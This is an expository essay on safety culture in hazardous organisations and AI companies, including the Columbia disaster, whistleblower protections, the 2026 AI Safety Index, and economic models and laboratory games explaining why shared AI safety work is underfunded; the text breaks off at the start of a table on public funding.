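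Counting incidents is a poor way to measure safety culture. In a 1996 study of hospital units, Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, expected better-led teams to make fewer medication errors. Instead, they tended to have higher recorded error rates, probably because their nurses were more willing to report errors. A low count can mean that an organisation is safe or that its staff are afraid to report incidents. Anonymous surveys partly avoid this problem. Stephanie Morrow and colleagues surveyed staff at 63 American nuclear plants for a 2014 study and found that plants with higher culture scores tended to perform better on safety. The correlations were modest, though, and staff may rate a plant's culture more highly because the plant runs well.

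### How one belief disabled Columbia's safeguards

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had fallen from the fuel tank and broken a hole in the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. Its 2003 report shows how the problem developed:

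1. NASA broke its own rule and nothing terrible happened. The design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could damage the shuttle, but debris struck the shuttle from its first flight in 1981.
2. The deviation became normal. The board found foam loss on 65 of the 79 flights with usable pictures. Engineers came to treat the damage as a repair job between flights.
3. The formal checks adopted the new standard. In October 2002 a large piece of foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster. Managers did not class this as an in-flight anomaly, and they approved the next launch. They ordered a study, but let its deadline slip until after Columbia's launch.
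4. The burden of proof reversed. Engineers who saw the film of Columbia's launch asked three times for pictures of the wing in orbit. Managers never obtained them, so the engineers had to show that the shuttle was in danger without the evidence that might have shown it.
5. The remaining checks gave way. Engineers estimated the damage with software calibrated on debris hundreds of times smaller. Safety staff attended the meetings but mostly deferred to the shuttle programme, which also paid for much of their work.

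The belief that foam was a maintenance problem weakened the design rule, the anomaly system, the launch review, the damage analysis and the safety office. Like OpenAI's shared package server, this belief was a common cause, but inspecting the equipment would not have revealed it.

NASA also inferred too much from its earlier luck. The board identified six earlier flights that had lost foam from the same part of the tank and returned safely. At 95% confidence, six safe returns are consistent with a chance of disaster as high as 39% per flight.

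The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already described this process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), calling it the normalisation of deviance. Before the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had seen damaged seals on several flights and had gradually come to accept more damage. Most of them followed the rules as they understood them. NASA reorganised its safety offices after Challenger, but the pattern returned.

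The danger from the foam looks more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time. The shuttle flew with waivers for more than 3,000 critical items, and NASA could not have grounded it over each one. But managers could easily have asked for pictures of the wing. They were also under pressure to finish the core of the International Space Station by February 2004, and some had a screensaver that counted down to the date.

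### The dispute over high-reliability organisations

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley began to study organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents. They observed work on aircraft carriers, in air traffic control and at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. On the carriers they found a strict hierarchy in quiet periods, but when the pace rose, whoever knew most about a problem made the decisions, whatever their rank. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who developed this research further, describe a seaman who reported losing a tool on deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. The carrier sent its airborne planes to land bases while the crew searched. The next day the seaman's commander praised him in a formal ceremony.

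Perrow based his doubts on accidents such as Three Mile Island, where small faults combined in ways that the operators could not see. He argued that attentive staff cannot reliably prevent what they cannot understand in time. Sagan instead studied an apparent success, the American nuclear forces, which had never had an accidental nuclear explosion, and found near-disasters in their records that outsiders knew nothing about. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear on the fence for an intruder, fired at it and raised the sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them.

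Both sides chose cases that suited their question. The Berkeley group picked organisations with good records and did not compare them with others that had the same habits and failed. Perrow and Sagan had no count of how many accidents those habits had prevented. The Wisconsin case supports both views, since nobody had found the wiring fault but an alert officer made up for it. A clean record does not settle the dispute either, because 30 years without a disaster shows with 95% confidence only that an organisation's true rate is below about one disaster every ten years.

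La Porte and Rochlin replied to their critics that they had described how these organisations worked and had not claimed that the organisations would stay safe. The organisations they studied had advantages that AI companies lack. An aircraft carrier on exercises could stop flights without losing customers, and its crew had decades of experience with similar aircraft. An AI developer would have to keep up the same habits while competing with rivals and replacing its main technology every few months.

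### Coxon's resignation and other departures

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving the company. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Neither company immediately commented. Anthropic had recently promised to put safety before speed when the two conflict.

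Jacob Coxon spent three years doing pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic knowledge, at Anthropic and another AI company, though the headline of Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) attributes all three years to Anthropic. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left before any of his equity vested. Giving up the equity makes his warning more credible, while the short stay limits what he could have seen. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would end up skipping steps in its oversight. His account is therefore a well-placed insider's prediction, and the evidence of actual lapses comes from the companies' own incident reports.

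According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, Coxon also claimed that executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than to the press. Outsiders can't check that directly, but *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger's reply suggests that at least some senior staff can speak frankly without leaving.

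Other researchers had left before Coxon. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". After Coxon, Robert O'Callahan left Google, where he had worked on faster and cheaper AI chips, because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. That objection would apply even at a company with an excellent safety culture.

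Departures are weak evidence about a whole company, because satisfied staff rarely say so publicly and worried staff who need the job may say nothing.

### Freedom to speak and legal protection

In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit agreements that threatened former staff with losing vested equity if they criticised the company. Anthropic renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements the same year, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a rating of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks. Meta still enforces a non-disparagement clause against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir. An arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book, and she faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach.

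Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Palisade Research's interviews about the dangers of AI feature mostly former employees because companies discourage current staff from talking, mainly through cultural pressure. He adds that some staff, especially at Anthropic, lack permission to talk. This is a commentator's second-hand account, and it seems to conflict with Hubinger's public reply. The two may differ because the rules are looser for senior people, or because staff can speak more freely on social media than in formal interviews.

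California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier AI developers from retaliating against covered employees who tell the authorities about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

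The law protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A pretraining researcher such as Coxon might not qualify, and the law does not protect a post on X. The law also suits warnings about a particular hazard better than a complaint that two companies are racing. California's general whistleblower law covers other workers, but it mainly protects reports of suspected lawbreaking.

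Illinois's SB 315 has similar clauses. Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. China has no framework for protecting whistleblowers, according to the Future of Life Institute. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner called for stronger protections in a statement for a US Senate hearing on rogue AI.

Company policies can go further than the law. The Future of Life Institute scored these policies from 0 to 10 on 29 features, drawn mostly from international standards. Anthropic scored 10 for anonymous two-way reporting, which lets investigators question a source without learning who it is, and OpenAI scored 0. Their scores were reversed for a separate channel for complaints about top executives. Every company scored 0 for monitoring for retaliation in the year after an investigation. A 0 can also mean that the raters found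 no information, so the scores partly measure openness.

### The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index

For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. It also sent nine companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew about, without fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the area grades. The table gives the overall results, the grades for two areas and the whistleblowing policy scores.

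| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Governance and accountability | Existential safety | Whistleblowing policy (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B | D+ | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | D+ | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C- | D | 5.6 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F | 4.7 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | F | 0.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | 0.5 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | F | 1.0 |
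| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | 0.0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | 0.5 |

The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades. The scorecard seems to round down, so Anthropic gets a C+ even though its score is only 0.04 below a B-. Rounding to the nearest grade would change six of the nine overall grades and leave Mistral as the only company with an F. The report's own text gives OpenAI a C+ in one place.

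Such details would not close the gap between the top three and the rest, but the gap may partly reflect how much each company publishes. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify company claims and that its method may undervalue safety culture. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral told AFP the framework does not suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify. That objection is reasonable for some of the technical measures, but a company that releases open models can still publish a whistleblowing policy.

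The institute also has a stake in some of its indicators. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, against building superintelligence. The institute aims to create reputational pressure, and several panel members campaign on AI risk. A panel with other views might have weighted the same evidence differently, though this doesn't make the grades wrong.

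The cutoff date matters more for the safety culture grades. Evidence collection ended on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's staff let the run continue and before Anthropic discovered its April breaches, so the grades don't reflect how either company handled its most revealing test of the year.

To assess reporting culture, the panel had to rely on news of disputes and resignations. Some cases had little to do with AI safety, such as a Google sales employee's complaint about a manager, which a London tribunal dismissed. OpenAI fired an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature. The company cited sexual discrimination, and the fact that the firing came after the executive's opposition does not establish retaliation. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had no reported cases, which could mean that their staff are content, afraid or of less interest to journalists.

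A staff survey would be much better evidence. The Future of Life Institute recommends that companies survey staff anonymously, with at least 70% agreeing that they can raise safety concerns without fear. That threshold is rather low, since it could leave 300 people in a company of 1,000 unsure or afraid. The institute's record lists no such survey for any of the nine companies, and no frontier developer appears to have published one. NASA surveyed its workforce after the Columbia disaster and found that some staff still thought managers did not welcome bad news.

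### Culture as a substitute for safeguards

When OpenAI broke up Leike's team in 2024, it said it was integrating the work more deeply across its research. Elon Musk has similarly argued that safety is everyone's job at xAI, where the Index panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. This argument has some merit, because a separate team can't fix a training environment it never sees.

At NASA, safety was officially everyone's job, but the people responsible for the schedule still prevailed. The Columbia board recommended an independent technical authority with its own funding, control over waivers, and no responsibility for schedule or cost. For an AI company, the equivalent question is who can stop a training run or a release over the objections of the people who want it. OpenAI's leadership can override its safety advisers, and the Future of Life Institute could not tell which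 body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release independently of executives.

Susan Silbey, a sociologist at MIT, argued in 2009 that talk of safety culture tends to direct attention to workers' attitudes and away from power and resources. Critics have grounds for a similar charge against AI companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports from the Index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Outsiders can check whether a company kept a pledge with a stated trigger, which they can't do with a promise to take safety seriously. Although the companies changed their rules deliberately and NASA drifted into accepting foam loss, all of them moved their standards towards what they were already doing.

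Measurable safeguards still depend on safety culture, and the charge goes too far if it implies otherwise. OpenAI's June alarm did no good because nobody stopped the run. The company's new 30-minute limit on unresolved alarms depends less on courage, but staff could still fall into the habit of clearing alarms without looking at them.

Companies could measure that habit directly and publish how long staff take to act on alarms, how often they wrongly clear one, how many safety objections delay a release, and what later happens to the people who raised those objections. They could also plant test alarms to find out how many problems staff miss or leave unreported, which they can't learn from a count of reports. Microsoft, Siemens and Volkswagen already publish annual figures on their whistleblowing systems, but none of the nine AI companies earned a point in the Index for tracking how well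 its system works.

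## Why shared safety goods are underfunded: economic models and laboratory games

A company that published how often its staff wrongly dismiss alarms would give its rivals useful information but bear all the embarrassment itself. Economists have studied such situations since the 1950s, first with mathematical models and later by paying volunteers to play simplified versions in a laboratory. The models show how safety work can go unfunded even when every company wants it done. The experiments show how closely people follow the models and what changes their behaviour.

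### Free-riding in numbers

Suppose four AI companies can each pay 10 million dollars to develop a safety tool, and each tool is worth 4 million to each company, whoever paid for it. Each tool is worth 16 million in total, so developing it leaves the group 6 million better off. But the company that pays gets back only 4 million, so it loses 6 million. The table shows one company's gain or loss, in millions, depending on what the other three do.

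| Other companies that pay | Result if it pays | Result if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 |

The company is always 6 million better off not paying. If each company looks only at its own result, nobody pays, although each of the four would have gained 6 million if everyone had paid. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when every company is careful and well informed.

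A company will pay alone only if its own benefit exceeds the cost. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough to supply the good alone. If one of the four companies had many more customers and valued the tool at 12 million, it would buy the tool and the other three would free-ride. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply this idea to states. A great power might set and enforce safety standards for its own reasons, and everyone else would benefit. They also warn that great powers acting separately could worsen the race between them.

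### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three kinds of public goods by how contributions to them combine. Each kind calls for a different remedy.

In the total-effort case, which the table shows, contributions add up. If AI companies pool examples of attacks in a shared database, each example helps a little. A company that contributes nothing reduces the total only slightly, so the temptation to free-ride is strong.

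When a shared good depends on its weakest link, the smallest contribution sets the level of protection for everyone. Hirshleifer imagined a low island where each citizen maintains one stretch of the sea wall, and the sea comes in at the lowest point. Similarly, if several developers have models that could help someone build a weapon, a thief will target the one with the worst security. A company that spends less than everyone else weakens its own protection too, so it has less to gain from free-riding. But each developer has to trust the others, because its good security is wasted if somebody else's is poor. If ten developers are each independently 95% likely to be careful, the chance that all ten are careful is only about 60%. A rich developer may therefore get more protection by helping a careless rival than by improving its own defences further.

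For a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to tell whether a model is deceiving its users, every developer can use it. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. They suggest concentrating resources on a few such problems and making sure the results reach everyone.

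Companies can fail to make a best-shot discovery because each hopes another will pay for it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Each of n companies receives a benefit b if at least one of them does the work, and the work costs c, which is less than b. Suppose that they can't agree on who should do it, and each waits with probability q. A company that acts gets b − c for certain. A company that waits gets b unless all the others wait too, so on average it gets b(1 − q^(n−1)). Neither choice is better than the other when q^(n−1) = c/b, which gives

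P(nobody acts) = q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If the work costs a quarter of what it is worth to each company, so that c/b is 0.25, the results are:

| Companies | Chance that a given company acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 13% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |

The problem is more likely to go unsolved when there are more companies, even though any one of them could solve it at a profit. With five companies, there is also a 46% chance that two or more waste money by paying for the same work. Companies can avoid both outcomes by discussing who will do the work, because the company they agree on has no reason to back out. In real research, unlike in the model, one attempt may fail, so some duplication is useful.

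### Races between developers

Competition adds to the free-rider problem, because careful work may let a rival get ahead. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's speed is its capability minus its safety level. The fastest team wins, and its system avoids disaster with probability s.

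A team that wins safely gets 1, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. A team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and if e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, and staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is better whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can't be safer than Δ/e without giving the runner-up a reason to lower its own safety level to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety level is at most 0.2, so the chance of disaster is at least 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the limit rises to 0.5. If the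 lead then shrinks to 0.1, the limit falls to 0.25.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when a team's speed depends more on cutting safety than on skill. They were surprised to find that the danger also grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that doesn't know a rival is close behind has less reason to take a risk.

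The model assumes a race with one winner and a finish line. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that AI development may instead be a permanent contest to stay ahead. They add that being first is not always an advantage, since a company that enters later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They limit their analysis to cases where being first is at least moderately valuable.

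Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, asked what would make two companies both choose to develop AI responsibly. They define four payoffs for a company:

- a if both companies are careful
- b if it is careful and the other is not
- c if it is careless and the other is careful
- d if both are careless

If p is the probability that the other company will be careful, it makes sense to be careful when

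pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

Companies are more likely to be careful when they trust each other more (which raises p), gain more from mutual care (a), lose less when they are careful alone (b), gain less from exploiting a careful rival (c), or suffer more when everyone is careless (d).

For example, let a be 5, b be 0, c be 6 and d be 2. Being careless is then better however much a company trusts its rival. If a regulator fines careless companies 1.5, c falls to 4.5 and d to 0.5, and being careful becomes the better choice if p is above 50%. The fine alone doesn't guarantee cooperation, but it gives companies a reason to build trust, which they can do by letting others see how they work. This openness need not conflict with the warning about information in the race model, because a company can show that it keeps its safety promises without revealing how close it is to a breakthrough.

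Drug companies also benefit from speed, yet most don't compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and customers have made safety failures expensive. These pressures are weaker for AI companies. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, regulators have trouble measuring it, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought anything from the company.

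### When the damage exceeds the company's worth

In theory, a company that has to pay for all the harm it causes will buy every safeguard that prevents more harm than it costs. The theory fails if an accident would cost more than the company owns.

Imagine that a company worth 50 billion dollars has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does 500 billion in damage. The expected damage is 5 billion a year. But the company, which lawyers call judgment-proof, can't lose more than 50 billion, so its own expected loss is only 0.5 billion a year. A safeguard that costs 1 billion a year and halves the risk would save the public 2.5 billion a year on average but the company only 0.25 billion, so the company has no financial reason to buy it.

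Insurance could help by making the company pay for the risk in advance. If the insurer can see what precautions a company takes, it can charge a careful company less. The law would have to require the insurance, because a company has no reason to insure against damages it could never pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts the most that insurers can cover for one company at about $20 billion. If the company in the example had to carry that much insurance on top of its own assets, halving the risk would save it $0.35 billion a year, still much less than the safeguard costs.

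This is why governments might have to be the insurer. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposed that developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on the risk of disaster. If the fee in the example reflected the full 5 billion in expected damage, halving the risk would save the company 2.5 billion, so the company would buy the safeguard. Because nobody knows the true risk, Trout would survey experts, including the developers, and pay more for answers that are more common than the respondents predicted, a method meant to reward honesty. It works only if respondents expect most others to be honest too, and Trout acknowledges that it needs more testing.

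He would use some of the money for safety research, through a matching scheme called quadratic financing. A project's total budget is the square of the sum of the square roots of the private contributions, and the government pays whatever those contributions don't cover. The 10-million-dollar tool would go ahead if each of the four companies gave 0.625 million, because (4 × √0.625)² = 10, and the government would add the remaining 7.5 million. If one company withdrew, the total would fall to 5.6 million, too little to fund the tool. Each company therefore has good reason to pay 0.625 million for something worth 4 million to it. But companies could cheat by paying into each other's projects or by posing as several contributors, so the scheme would need policing.

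In his later paper, Trout concludes that inability to pay is not the main problem for the largest developers. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each absorb a $20 billion loss, although in 2025 many startups could not. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would act very differently if they had to keep that much in cash, but this is an intuition rather than a measurement. His conclusion also depends partly on the $20 billion figure, since a company that can pay that much may still be unable to pay $500 billion.

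Trout considers competition and the cost of research at least as important. Competition can discourage safety research even when rivals can't copy the results. Suppose a study costs 10 million dollars and saves one cent each time someone uses a model. A company whose model is used 2 billion times would save 20 million dollars. If four companies split those uses equally, each would save only 5 million, so none would pay for the study.

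An insurer that covered every developer would not have this problem. It would receive the whole 16 million that the tool in the first example is worth, so it would pay 10 million. It also wouldn't care which developer won the race. Trout therefore recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks only, from a single specialised insurer, preferably one the developers own together, much as nuclear operators insure one another. American car insurers already fund an institute that tests how well cars protect people in crashes, though Trout notes that such cooperation between insurers is unusual.

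Insurance also has weaknesses. An insured company may take less care, which economists call moral hazard, and insurers don't always notice. People also can't buy insurance for harm they intend to cause. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the paper.

### What people do in laboratory games

Experimenters can test some of these predictions by letting people play for real money. In a 2002 experiment by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, players in groups of four each received 20 units of money and decided how much to put into a shared project. Each unit they put in paid 0.4 units to each of the four players. The proportions match the first example, where a company pays 10 for a tool worth 4 to everyone.

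The model predicts that nobody will contribute. In experiments of this kind, people usually give around half of what they have at first, then less as they see others holding back. About 59% of players gave nothing in the last round without punishment in Fehr and Gächter's experiment.

In other rounds, players could see what each person had given and pay to punish them. Each unit spent on punishment cost the target three. By the last of these rounds, about 39% of players gave everything and 78% gave at least 15 of their 20 units. The groups changed every round, so players who punished free-riders could not benefit if those free-riders gave more later.

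Punishment doesn't work everywhere. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar game in 16 places around the world and reported in 2008 that in some cities, including Athens and Muscat, people often punished players who had contributed more than they had themselves, and contributions stayed low. AI companies would also find it harder than the players to see who had contributed, because much safety work stays inside the company. They do have one easy way to punish free-riders, which is to exclude them. A group that shares information about attackers can shut out a member that never contributes any, but exclusion doesn't work for published papers, which anyone can read.

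Weakest-link games test trust rather than generosity. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil (1990) had groups of 14 to 16 people each choose a number from 1 to 7. Each player received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

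Almost nobody chose 1 in the first round, and 31% chose 7. But by the fourth round, the lowest number in every group was 1, and by the tenth, 72% of players were choosing 1. Nearly everyone chose 7 when the experimenters removed the cost of choosing a high number, but choices fell again once they restored it. Making safeguards cheaper might therefore help developers cooperate a great deal, but only as long as the safeguards stay cheap.

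Group size also matters. When the same two people played together repeatedly, 12 of 14 pairs settled on 7. Roberto Weber found in 2006 that some larger groups also kept their numbers high if they began as pairs and slowly added members who knew what the group had done before. This suggests that a strict AI safety agreement may last longer if it starts with two or three developers and others join later than if it includes everybody from the start.

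Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg's 2012 game modeled climate change, but it also applies to a danger that begins at an unknown threshold. Each member of a group of ten had 10 chips that cost 10 cents each to contribute and 10 that cost 1 euro each. Every contributed chip earned each member 5 cents. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost 15 euros. Most groups reached this threshold when they knew what it was. When they knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, nearly all failed, even though players could make non-binding pledges beforehand. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made much less difference.

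This happens because uncertainty about the threshold turns a coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma. If the threshold is known to be 150 chips and the other nine players have given 15 each, the last player can avoid losing 15 euros by giving 15 chips, which cost 6 euros. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The player who gives it gains 15 cents from the lower risk, plus the 5 cents that every chip earns each player. An expensive chip costs 1 euro, so it isn't worth giving for that player, although it is worth 2 euros to the ten players together.

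In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups could still cooperate if the range of uncertainty was narrow enough, but cooperation collapsed when the range was slightly wider. Research that only partly reduces the uncertainty may therefore change very little.

Nobody knows how capable an AI model has to be before it could cause a catastrophe, or how much safety work would prevent one. Developers might cooperate more easily around a threshold they can all measure, such as a score on an agreed test, even if the real danger begins at a different level. But the threshold would have to be hard to change, and several companies have already weakened their promises to pause.

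Most players in these experiments were students playing for small stakes, whereas a company has lawyers, shareholders and years to think. The games are best for learning which conditions make cooperation easier or harder, and can't be used to predict how much a particular developer will spend.

### Games framed as AI races

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up people to play AI developers, who chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved a player forward 1 step. Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but increased their risk of a setback if they won or tied. A player who always chose Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% risk, depending on the version of the game. The race lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

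The researchers predicted before the experiment that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the difference was not significant. They also expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices, and it did not.

The clearest other pattern in the 2,888 decisions by 338 people was that players responded to each other. If an opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same rose by roughly 80 to 90%. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to keep choosing it.

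The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being one step further ahead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26%, but that result was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. After a player chose Unsafe and the opponent chose Safe, being ahead seemed to make the player slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Because the researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, another experiment needs to confirm them.

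Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which successful strategies spread. With strong competition between strategies, players who always chose Unsafe did best at low risk, and players who started Safe and then responded to their opponent did best at high risk. But the version that best fitted the human data included so much random behaviour that success hardly affected which strategies spread, so the fit does little to explain why people behaved as they did.

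In the game, only the player who chose Unsafe risked a setback, while an AI accident could also hurt competitors and the public. The experiment therefore tests whether competition makes people take risks with their own money, but not whether they would impose risks on others.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses the same rules with language models as the players and extends the game to more than two companies. It reports that frontier models chose more extreme strategies than people did. Researchers therefore can't simply use cheaper AI models in place of people to learn how human executives would behave.

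### Reasons to expect more cooperation

The prisoner's dilemma is a single meeting between players who care only about profit, but AI companies deal with each other repeatedly. In the first example, a company earns 6 million each round if all four pay. If it stops paying, it earns 12 million once, and then nothing if the others stop too. Continuing to pay is therefore at least as profitable if the chance of another round is 50% or higher. This works only if the companies can see who has paid. Askell and colleagues warn that cooperation is harder to sustain if AI advances so quickly that there may not be another round.

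Companies also share a reputation, so each has a reason to want its rivals to be safe. Suppose this raises the value of the tool in the first example from 4 to 7 million for each company. A company that buys the tool alone then still loses 3 million, instead of 6. It will pay alone only if the value rises above 10 million, and then the companies face the volunteer's dilemma, because each would rather another company paid. Trout counts shared reputation among the AI industry's problems because companies can free-ride on a good reputation too.

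A stronger reason for optimism is that some safety work helps sell products. Banks hesitate to rely on a chatbot that invents facts, so a company that solved this problem would gain customers. The same is true of other frequent failures that users notice. Training on human feedback is a safety technique that also helps make chatbots useful, and companies have refined it voluntarily.

Rare disasters are different because customers can't tell which model is less likely to cause one. Trout cites a survey in which about 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Fewer said "much more" when the question also mentioned everyday problems such as biased decisions, which he takes as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. The effect of rewording one question is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the economic theory. Companies will probably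 do a lot of safety work, but too little of the kind that prevents rare accidents affecting outsiders.

A company may also do research partly to understand research done by others. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 that firms with their own researchers are better at using outside discoveries. This reduces free-riding, since a developer with no safety researchers would get little from a rival's published work.

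Finally, many of the people who run these companies care how their products affect others. Askell and colleagues treat a company motivated only by profit as a worst case, and they worry that treating companies as purely profit-driven could encourage them to act that way.

### Is AI safety a global public good?

Some researchers and international bodies describe AI safety as a global public good, like a stable climate. Blomquist and colleagues, who do not all agree with every point in their paper, see advantages in this description because it explains why markets alone will supply too little safety and gives governments a reason to spend money and work together. But people use the phrase differently. A 2024 statement from a meeting of AI scientists in Venice applied it mainly to technical safety measures, while the Manhattan Declaration of the same year applied it to scientific understanding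 of AI.

If a safeguard prevents a worldwide disaster, everyone benefits and no country can be excluded, even if the tools used to prevent it are private.

Blomquist and colleagues raise several objections to the idea, including that when everybody shares a responsibility, each may leave it to the others. A handful of companies and countries build the most capable models, and calling safety a global task could make them less accountable than they should be. This is a serious danger in speeches and treaties, but governments can avoid it by holding each developer fully responsible for the harm its own model does, while many countries pay for research that helps all developers.

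A duty to share discoveries could also discourage private investment. A company may decide not to fund work that would give it an advantage over rivals if others expect it to share the results. But the duty does no harm where the company would not have paid for the work anyway, as with the 10-million-dollar tool.

A harder problem is that safety and capability often improve together. Better methods for seeing what happens inside a model help people supervise it, and may also help them build a stronger one. A government that shares such methods could strengthen a rival. Companies can also present ordinary product improvements as safety work, which critics call safety-washing. Blomquist and colleagues think some things are fairly easy to share, such as incident response plans, safety testing methods, tools that detect harmful content and ways to shut a system down. Research on making very capable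 models follow human intentions is much harder to separate from research that makes them more capable. For sensitive work, they suggest using trusted intermediaries or publishing the general method without the details.

Poorer countries also worry that they may have to meet safety rules written by rich countries that already have the technology, just as they feared that limits on emissions would stop them from industrialising. Climate negotiators responded with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which countries that did more to cause the problem are expected to do more about it. Applied to AI, this principle would put most of the cost on the countries and companies that build frontier models. It would also fit the weakest-link case, because a country that can't afford basic monitoring puts other countries at risk, and those that paid for its monitoring would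 be protecting themselves too.

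## Who pays for shared safety work: budgets and staff counts

Companies have little reason to pay for safety work that helps their rivals as much as themselves. Governments, philanthropists and a few jointly funded programmes pay for some of it. Their budgets for this work are tiny compared with what AI companies spend on computing, but that alone doesn't show they are too small.

### Public institutes and research funds

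The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test advanced models for dangers such as help with hacking or biological weapons. In 2026 the US government renamed its centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The other funders in the table mostly give grants to outside researchers.

| Institute or fund | Amount | Period | Who pays | What it buys |
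|---|---|---|---|---|
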